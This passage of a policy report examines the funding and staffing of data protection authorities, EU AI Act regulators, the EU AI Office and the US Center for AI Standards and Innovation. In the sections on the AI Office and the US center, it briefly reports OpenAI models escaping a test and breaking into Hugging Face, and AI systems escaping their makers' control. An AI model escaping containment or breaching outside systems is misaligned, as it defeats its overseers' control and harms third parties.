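2. If the reply does not satisfy it, it issues an opinion with a deadline for compliance.
3. It can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can rule that the state broke EU law.
4. If the state still does nothing, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for fines.

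The Commission decides whether to start this process, which often takes years. An authority that is short of money cannot start it.

### Budgets and staff since the GDPR

The Commission's first evaluation of the GDPR, in June 2020, found that data protection authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019. But *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, reported that complaints, data breach reports and cross-border cases had also risen, and that resources differed enough between member states to affect what authorities could do.

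The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, has surveyed its members several times, most fully in *Overview on resources made available by Member States* (2022). Germany's 18 authorities had by far the largest combined budget in 2021, €94.8 million according to the law firm Alston & Bird, or about €1.14 per resident. France spent about €22 million (€0.32 per resident) and Ireland €19.1 million (roughly €3.80). The firm warned that such comparisons are rough because the authorities have different responsibilities.

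Comparing budgets per resident is especially misleading for Ireland, because Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters there and the Irish authority supervises them on behalf of the whole EU. Its budget came to about four cents per EU resident. The budget grew from €1.7 million in 2013 to €11.7 million in 2018, but for 2020 the authority asked for an increase of €5.9 million and received €1.6 million.

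National data protection authorities employed fewer engineers than lawyers. In 2020 Johnny Ryan of the web browser company Brave found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists, and that almost a third of the specialists worked in Germany. Ryan had a complaint against Google pending in Ireland, so he was hardly neutral, but his report relied on the authorities' own numbers.

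In the 2021 survey, only 18% of the authorities considered their overall budget sufficient. According to Riehle (2024), in *GDPR in Practice*, researchers for the FRA study held 70 interviews with staff of the authorities in all 27 states between June 2022 and June 2023. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* reported that underfunding and staff shortages were hampering the authorities' work.

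Regulators have an incentive to say they need more money, so these survey answers are weak evidence on their own. An outside estimate is more useful. The Dutch authority, citing a study by the consulting firm KPMG, said that it needed about 470 people when it had fewer than 200 and a backlog of thousands of complaints.

### Ireland's backlog and the cross-border procedure

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads any cross-border case against it. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a binding vote. Companies have benefited from delays in this system, most of which campaigners blame on Ireland.

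The size of the Irish backlog depends on which cases are counted. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that Ireland had left 98% of 164 major cases unresolved. Ireland's data protection authority reported that it had concluded about 60% of the cross-border complaints it led. Many of those complaints were individual disputes that a company could settle by, for example, deleting someone's data, while the Council counted large cases that needed a formal decision.

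Two complaints filed on the day the GDPR took effect help separate the causes of delay. Noyb, a campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, accused Google and Facebook of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The French authority handled the Google complaint itself because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, within eight months of the complaint.

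The Facebook complaint went to Ireland, which circulated a draft decision in October 2021, about 40 months later. Other authorities objected, the board ruled in December 2022, and Ireland announced fines of €390 million against Facebook and Instagram in January 2023. The dispute between authorities was a serious delay, but it took only about 15 of the 55 months. More investigators would probably have shortened the Irish stage, though not to the eight months the French case took, because that case was simpler and the Irish authority expected the companies to challenge any procedural mistake in court.

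Funding explains the size of the penalties less well. Ireland's data protection authority proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million, and the fine rose to €225 million after the European Data Protection Board intervened. In 2023 the Irish authority did not want to fine Meta for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but the board required a fine, which came to €1.2 billion. The authority had the staff to reach a decision in both cases, but other regulators thought its proposed penalties too lenient.

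The best figures for defenders of the system come from the Commission's second evaluation, in July 2024. Authorities had imposed more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion, and nearly all the authorities had gained staff since 2020. Ireland accounted for €2.8 billion of the fines, more than twenty times what its authority had received in funding since 2018. The fines go to the state, not the regulator, and companies have appealed many of the largest ones. They also come from a small number of cases, so they are a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary complaint.

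In late 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or up to 27 for a complex case. Even under the 27-month limit, the Facebook draft would have been at least 13 months late. Like the American laws that ordered new car safety rules, the regulation sets deadlines but provides no money for meeting them.

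### Whether anyone has enforced the resource clause

Before the GDPR, the Commission won cases against Germany, Austria and Hungary for interfering with the independence of their data protection authorities. In the Austrian case, decided in 2012, the Court of Justice objected that the authority's office was part of the Federal Chancellery and staffed by its officials, but accepted that the authority did not need its own budget. The GDPR later required each authority to have a separate public budget, which at least makes its funding easier to see.

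The Commission is not known to have taken any state to the Court for underfunding its data protection authority. The closest it came to enforcement concerned the speed of investigations. After the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained that the Commission was not supervising Ireland properly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined the Commission's monitoring. In 2023 the Commission agreed to collect updates on large cross-border investigations every two months.

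The Court also relied on the clause in January 2025, in a case about the Austrian authority's refusal to handle a man's complaint. The authority considered his complaints excessive because he had sent 77 in about 20 months. The Court ruled that the number alone did not justify a refusal, and that the authority would have to show he was abusing the system. It added that states must give their authorities enough resources to deal with all the complaints they receive, and must increase those resources if necessary. Judge Mehta had no such duty to point to in the Chemical Safety Board case and could only refer the Board back to Congress.

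The ruling did not give the Austrian authority any staff. It may worsen a shortage in the short run, because an overloaded office now has less freedom to turn complaints away.

It is hard to tell how much the clause has raised budgets. They rose after the EU adopted the GDPR, but the law also gave the authorities much more work and made privacy more prominent politically, so governments might have spent more even without the clause. In 2014, before the GDPR, FRA found that most of the authorities it studied called themselves underfunded and understaffed and could not afford good specialists. Despite the higher budgets, FRA reached much the same conclusion in its 2024 report.

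The heads of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also warned in the EDPB's *Lack of resources puts enforcement of individuals’ data protection rights at risk* (2022) that their 2023 budget would be "significantly too small". The Commission proposes that budget, and the Parliament and Council approve it.

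### National AI authorities and the date most states missed

The AI Act gave each member state until 2 August 2025 to name two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale and in use, and can demand documents, order corrections and impose penalties. A notifying authority approves and monitors the private bodies that certify some of the riskier systems.

One week before the deadline, most states were behind schedule, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found this position:

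| Progress by June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A draft law, an announcement or one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

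At least 21 of the 27 states missed the deadline, counting Finland, Italy and Slovenia, whose laws took effect after it. In June 2026, Germany's draft law still had to pass both chambers of parliament.

Even the first row may overstate Denmark's progress. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper report, said in August 2026 that the country had not yet named a national supervisor. New rules requiring chatbots to tell users that they are AI had just taken effect. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 law covered only the parts of the act that applied then.

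The Commission's list of national contact points also grew slowly. Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance* reported in September 2025 that seven states had an official contact point. By April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed eight, three of them still awaiting a final national decision. On the same page, the Commission warns that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against states that fail to name an authority.

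The public knows much less about AI authorities' funding. Member states had to report these authorities' staff and budgets by August 2025, but under the AI Act the reports go to a board of national representatives, and no one has to publish them. The few known sums are small. Spain set aside about €5 million to set up its AI agency. The Dutch government gave its data protection authority €1 million in 2023 to coordinate oversight of algorithms, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026.

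Most states are assigning the work to existing agencies. Ireland named 15 and planned a new national AI office to coordinate them. The Dutch draft law names ten, including the financial regulators. This saves the cost of creating a new body, and a medicines agency knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would. But it also hides any shortage of resources, as happened when Congress gave new duties to the US standards agency. A government can designate authorities without hiring anyone, which meets the first requirement of Article 70 but ignores the third, that the authorities have adequate resources.

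### How late authorities helped to postpone the rules

The AI Act's heaviest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants or that control safety functions in products. In July 2026 the EU postponed them in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
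| AI in products that already need safety certification | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main reasons given in the regulation's preamble are that technical standards and national authorities were both late. Companies would have had to obey detailed rules without agreed ways of showing compliance and, in some countries, without a supervisor to ask. The late standards alone might have justified a delay. But governments that had not set up their authorities also sat in the Council that approved the postponement, and they gained 16 months in which the missing authorities would matter less.

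The delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems reduces the immediate need for staff but does not remove it. The act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and many of its transparency rules since August 2026. The revision also adds a ban on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. People still need an authority to receive their complaints about banned systems.

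A government can use the extra time to hire specialists or to put off the decision again. If the experience of the data protection authorities is a guide, the legal requirement will make a shortage easier to criticize but will not ensure that finance ministers end it.

### The Commission's AI Office

The Commission itself supervises general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to penalize companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

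The office got off to a slow start. More than 100 days after its creation in 2024, it had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*. Its published staff numbers cover different groups of people:

| Date | Whole office | People on the AI Act or in the safety unit |
|---|---|---|
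| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the act |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| October 2026 | | About 40 in the safety unit |

The first row comes from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who wanted more than 200 people working on the rules. The second comes from a Commission reply to Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which also stated that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds. The July figure comes from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

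The AI Office as a whole grew by about two thirds in that time, but the group checking the most advanced models hardly grew in the months when its powers took effect, although the Commission planned to expand. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the office wanted 53 more people, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 to monitor companies.

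The EU AI Office also has a modest budget. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put it at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million that the United Kingdom initially gave its AI safety institute. At least two of the office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025. The institute has no AI Act to enforce, so it can spend its money on research and testing, while the European office also has to write guidance and run legal investigations.

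The July 2026 revision made the office responsible for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company or corporate group makes both, with some exceptions, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The office must answer national authorities' requests for action on these systems within four months. This relieves the states of some difficult cases but moves the cost of handling them to Brussels.

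The preamble to the revision says the Commission should give the office "adequate human, financial and technical resources", including enough permanent experts, but "without prejudice to" the EU's yearly budget procedure and its next long-term budget. Even the EU's own enforcement office therefore has a claim to enough money only if the budget provides it. American statutes use "subject to the availability of appropriations" for much the same purpose.

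Despite its small team, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Checking the answers takes more people than sending the questions. In *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary, AI Founders expected so small a team to act selectively on complaints and reported that eight think tanks had asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030.

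Enforcement was also slow for other reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarized a *New York Times* investigation that blamed limited staff and money, but also fears that strict rules would make Europe less competitive. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the rules covered the breach, and a larger office would have had the same legal difficulty.

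*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had happened and what the companies had changed. That month, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and AI researchers wrote to EU leaders, pointing out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about their own models. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results and the amount of computing power used.

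## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute tests AI, and its work overlaps with that of the EU's AI Office. Congress has since given it about $10 million a year but has never passed a law establishing it. By contrast, most of the American bodies described so far had legal duties but had to wait for funding.

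The office is easy to change because it rests on executive decisions. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign models. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

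The center mainly tests AI models before companies release them. Large developers have signed voluntary agreements to give it early access, and it looks mostly for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) told its clients. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the center to grow, points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software tools around it, so testers have to try many setups to find out what it can do. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's work to check whether it succeeded by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

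### Tasks from two presidents

AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies, lists Biden's 2023 order as defunct. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. It had given NIST 270 days to do several things:

- write a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and another on developing such software securely
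- start creating benchmarks for what AI models can do, especially in cyberattacks and biology
- write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm
- help set up places where developers could test their models

NIST published both guides in July 2024, as the 270-day deadline arrived. Meeting the deadline was unusual for an unfunded mandate, though writing guidance costs far less than testing models.

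The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a longer list. IFP combined it with the tasks in Lutnick's announcement and sorted them into four kinds of work:

1. Bring AI experts into the government, partly through hackathons, and work with the Defense Department's research agency on understanding and controlling models.
2. Build tests and standards. The tests should show, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons or contains a hidden backdoor, and the standards should cover subjects such as secure government data centers.
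3. Run those tests continuously on American and foreign models, follow how other countries use AI, and help set up a body through which banks and utilities would share reports of AI-enabled attacks.
4. Pass on the findings, represent the United States in international standards bodies, and deal with industry.

IFP notes that the plan lists what agencies "should" do, which does not legally bind them. Nobody could sue over a neglected item on this list the way environmental groups sued over the Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule.

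Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, does not mention the center. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary testing framework. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The three agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, although Congress gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer security in 1987 partly to limit the NSA's role.

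The order rules out mandatory licensing and applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, described it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had declined to sign on 21 May. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the framework was complete. The center has a role in the framework because other agencies find the center useful, but they could replace it.

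### What Congress authorized and what it provided

Before the institute existed, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop AI measurements and standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The law was part of the defense act that also created the National Cyber Director, and it authorized more money for this work each year through fiscal 2025.

| Fiscal year | Authorized for all of NIST's AI work | Money for the center |
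|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $64.0 million | Did not yet exist |
| 2022 | $70.4 million | Did not yet exist |
| 2023 | $77.4 million | Did not yet exist |
| 2024 | $85.2 million | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $93.7 million | About $10 million, plus half of a $10 million loan |
| 2026 | None | Up to $10 million, plus the other half of the loan |

The two columns measure different things. NIST also does AI research in its other laboratories and pays for it from one large account, so no single line in the budget shows how much of the authorized money arrived. But the authorization clearly allowed a much larger center in 2024 and 2025 than Congress funded. The words "up to" also set a maximum for the center without guaranteeing it any money.

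The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. The fund approved it before the Action Plan existed to fund narrower work, mainly evaluating models and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless some of it was left over, the center began fiscal 2027 with about $10 million, down from about $15 million the year before, even though Congress had cut nothing.

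The administration requested more money for the center in fiscal 2027. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, shows the center's budget growing from $11 million to $28 million, though IFP gives the request as $27 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, a reduction of about 16% for the programs other than the center.

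The House markup of the 2027 bill gave the laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the request. NIST's summary lists that as one sum, so it does not show whether the center would get its increase, and as of June there was no Senate version. A shortage of money at NIST is a weak excuse for leaving the center out, because Congress put $663 million into NIST's 2026 budget for local projects that members had chosen, about 66 times what it allowed the center.

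Like the Chemical Safety Board, NIST is running on the stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. In November, Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he heard nobody talking about finishing the yearly spending bills (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The replacement announced in the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026) would give NIST temporary funding until 19 March 2027 rather than a full-year budget. Disagreements between the House and Senate still left a shutdown possible, according to Williams (2026), in *House Releases Government Funding Bill Through March 19*.

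A stopgap to 19 March would hurt the center more than most offices because it would delay a large increase in the center's funding. At a yearly rate of $10 million, the center would have spent about $4.7 million by then. If Congress then provided the full $28 million, the center would have to spend the remaining $23.3 million in the last six and a half months of the fiscal year, more than four times as fast as before. It would need to hire dozens of specialists in that time, and many would want to know whether the funding would continue.

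### An estimate of the full cost

IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center. A "limited" one, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests for the main risks and write some standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign governments. An "equipped" one, at $84 million, could do everything in the Action Plan.

The estimate starts with pay. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for every employee, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's running costs. That comes to about $350,000 a person. The multiplier matches NIST's own ratio of internal costs to salaries. IFP then estimated how many people each task needed, after talking to members of AI testing organizations and looking at staffing at similar bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute. For the equipped center, the four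 kinds of work cost:

- $3.5 million for bringing in experts
- $24.6 million for building tests and standards
- $13.7 million for running tests and following AI developments
- $10.2 million for sharing findings and dealing with industry and other countries

These add up to $52 million, or about 149 people. IFP added managers and support staff, then 10% for other overhead. On top of that larger sum, it allowed 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Working backwards from the two totals gives roughly this breakdown:

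| | Limited center | Equipped center |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Other overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |
| Number of people | About 57 | About 185 |

With IFP's published ratio of one support person for every six to ten technical staff, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million, slightly below $84 million. That difference is small compared with the effect of the pay assumption. At $200,000 each, the rate used for the hypothetical robot office, the same 185 people would cost $37 million, and the whole center about $48 million after adding IFP's percentages for overhead, contracts and computing. But $200,000 is probably too low, because a center that has to hire people away from AI companies can't pay them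 like ordinary federal staff. Even IFP's single rate understates what senior researchers would cost.

Other assumptions could raise or lower the estimate. IFP expected a finished test to last many years before needing a major update, freeing its builders for other work. This looks optimistic. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests and "overfit" to them. A secret test will last longer, but much more capable models may still need a harder one. The computing allowance also looks small if the center has to watch models work for hours on realistic hacking tasks.

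IFP assumed that the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security would share the cost of tests involving weapons. Companies can help too. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, which it developed with the center. Its 600 questions cover chemical methods that could make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tried them on about 30 leading models, which got about half of them right and usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Fenkell said Scale could build such tests in any field the government wanted.

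The partnership gave the center a test it might not have been able to build itself, although the test took 20 months from the announcement in February 2025. The center also has to rely on a company that works for the AI industry. Fenkell thought the government should do the analysis and make the decisions, but it needs enough experts of its own to judge a contractor's work. NIST lacked that independence when it accepted the NSA's random number generator.

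### The House bill and a ceiling set by appropriators

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the center into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and change the center's name to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

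Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted a higher figure, but not if it would endanger the bill.

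Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave a more specific reason for the low figure, citing two people familiar with the talks. They said a procedural rule bars introduced bills from allocating more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for the center. Authorizing committees usually set the figure that later limits appropriators, but here the appropriators limited the authorizers first. If an appropriator later cited the $20 million as the legal maximum, that number would have come from the appropriators' own committee.

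The bill would authorize $20 million for the center, less than the $28 million Trump requested for 2027. If it passed unchanged, any House member could object to an appropriation that matched the president's request. At least in the annual appropriations process, the center is better off with no authorized sum than with one that is too low. At IFP's rates, $20 million would pay for about 44 people and $100 million for about 220.

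The committee approved five other bills that day that would give NIST more AI work:

- better ways of measuring how much energy and water data centers use
- voluntary guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI models
- a pilot program on how developers should document their models
- research and standards for working out where digital content came from
- a voluntary program to track flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems

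None of these bills would by itself give NIST any money. NIST would have to pay for the work from its laboratory budget until appropriators added funds, and the House markup would cut that budget by 14%. Guidelines and a pilot program might need only a few people each, but tracking AI flaws could need many more. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every flaw in its existing database of software vulnerabilities because it could not keep pace with new ones.

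### The British institute

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which opened in the same month as the American center, is a natural comparison because it does similar work and also has no power to regulate companies. Transformer put its funding at almost six times the center's and its staff at more than three times. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the center's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The ratios differ because Transformer counted the loan and used $15 million for the center, while the Associated Press used $10 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

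That is also close to IFP's $84 million, but this adds little support to the estimate, since IFP modeled it partly on the British institute. IFP also calculates that the center would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it.

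The British institute's findings are more visible than the center's. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from the center. The center may have found others that the companies did not mention, and some of its work is probably classified. It has also published useful reports, including a September 2025 comparison that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than American ones and much easier to manipulate. But it has published no new reports since June 2026, which makes its recent work hard for outsiders to judge.

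Money can explain much of this gap. With three times the staff, the British institute can test more models and spend longer on each. Its staff are also closer to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director.

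### How far money explains the center's weak influence

The center's worst setbacks in 2026 had little to do with its budget. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Since then NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the center along with the rest of his agency. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason.

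In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its evaluations. Posting a finished report costs almost nothing, so a larger budget would not have prevented this. The halt may make funding harder to get, because supporters have no recent results to show appropriators. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the center still wasn't publishing them.

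Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the technology only days earlier, and that Fall received a briefing on what it could do. The center's supporters want money for this kind of testing, but the results seem to have mattered little to the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential aides, cabinet secretaries and business leaders.

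IFP draws a different lesson from the same events, arguing that the government was unprepared despite more than a year of warning that such models were coming. Officials had to assemble a task force hurriedly, and CISA still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release. A better-funded center might have built its tests earlier and told other agencies what to expect. This is plausible and is the best argument for the larger budget, but the center's advice would have helped only if it reached people prepared to act on it.

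Another possible explanation is the center's lack of legal authority. Transformer pointed out that neither companies nor federal officials are legally required to listen to it. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check that they comply, and the center can't check unless the companies cooperate.

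Authority can't be the whole explanation either, because the British institute has no such powers and still gets access and attention. Britain differs from the United States in money, staff and political connections at once, so comparing the two can't separate their effects, though the American record helps somewhat. Transformer described the center's staff as among the best technical experts in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models do what their developers intend. This small, expert team was already testing the most important models. It lacked a secure director, freedom to publish and a regular place in the decisions, and a larger appropriation would not provide any of these. Money probably explains most of the difference in how many models the two bodies can test, but little of the difference in their influence.

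The administration seems to be bringing the center closer to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office.

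Some people think this could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Others fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Both could happen, which would give the center the influence it lacked but leave outsiders with less reason to trust its results.

### Whether it should exist without a statute

There is a reasonable argument that the center should not exist until Congress passes a law for it. Elected legislators are supposed to decide what the government does to private companies and on what terms. The center is part of the department that administers export controls, so a company that gives it a model may reasonably wonder how voluntary its cooperation is. A statute could specify what the center may do with a company's secrets, when it must publish, and whether other officials may use its findings against the company. Without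 one, a commerce secretary can change the center's mission and a White House aide can remove its director, as both have done. Closing the center would force Congress to decide whether it wants an AI testing body.

The legal part of this argument is weak. Congress has funded the center specifically, which under GAO's doctrine is usually enough authority for something new, and the 2020 act already covers AI standards and measurement at NIST. The democratic part is stronger, since a few words in a spending bill give the center almost no guidance on how to behave. But if the center closed while Congress deliberated, it would lose its staff, who are its main asset. After Congress closed the OTA, it took seven years to get a technology assessment from another body, and AI researchers can find better-paid work much faster than most civil servants.

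A statute would not have prevented everything that happened in 2026. The Election Assistance Commission has existed by statute since 2002, and the White House still emptied all its seats this year. But a legal duty to publish evaluations would have made the June halt harder to impose, and a member of Congress could have held officials to that duty.

Obernolte's bill would keep the center at NIST and write its current work into law. It would also order a study of whether the center needs more powers or should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected that, with that law and $20 million, the center would do much the same work as now, "maybe a little bit better". Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's job of promoting business could conflict with finding fault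 with American companies' products.

A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million. It would move the center out of NIST and have it license the private auditors that AI companies would be required to hire, though companies could ignore the auditors' recommendations. It would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats thought this provision was too broad, so the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

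## Fees, levies and other ways to pay for a safety body

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would make AI companies hire private auditors but leave the government's own testing center dependent on a yearly appropriation. Legislatures have other ways to pay for oversight. Many charge the regulated industry user fees. Some of these fees pay for a particular service, such as reviewing a new drug. Others are levies, which every company in the industry owes whether or not it has requested a service. A legislature can also give a body a permanent source of money, let it borrow or accept donations, or make a duty take effect only once it is funded.

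US federal officials must deposit the money they receive in the Treasury unless a statute lets their agency keep it, so an agency cannot simply start charging companies and spend the proceeds. Many fee laws let the agency spend the fees only in the amounts that each year's appropriation act allows, so Congress can still stop the spending even though the industry pays for it.

| Route | Who pays | Who sets the amount | Who can cut it off |
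|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review fees | Drug companies | Congress, every five years, after the agency negotiates with industry | Congress, every year |
| Nuclear regulator's fees | Reactor owners and other license holders | The regulator, to match its appropriation | Congress, every year |
| Chemical review fees | Chemical makers and importers | The environment agency, up to a legal limit | Congress, every year |
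| Consumer finance bureau | The Federal Reserve | The bureau's director, up to a legal limit | Congress by a new law, or a director who asks for nothing |
| Foundation for NIST (proposed) | Donors | Donors | Donors |
| New York's AI charge | Large AI developers | The state's financial regulator, from its costs | The state legislature |

### Drug review fees since 1992

In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took more than two years to approve a new drug, and manufacturers and patients blamed a shortage of reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, FDA accepted targets for how quickly it reviews applications. It now aims to act on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six.

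FDA's fee for a full prescription drug application rose from $100,000 in fiscal 1993 to about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026. Manufacturers also pay a yearly fee for their approved products. Together these fees bring in more than $1 billion a year, roughly two-thirds of what FDA spends on reviewing prescription drugs.

In 2002 GAO reported that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, and that the fees had let FDA expand its review staff by 77% in eight years. An ordinary appropriation of the same size might have sped up reviews as much. In a 2003 article, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues concluded that approval times depended on the size of the staff but not on the source of its funding.

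Congress also tried to prevent later appropriators from using the fees as a reason to cut FDA's budget. FDA may collect them only if it keeps spending a minimum amount of appropriated money on reviews. But GAO found that FDA met this condition partly by moving people and money from its other work to reviews.

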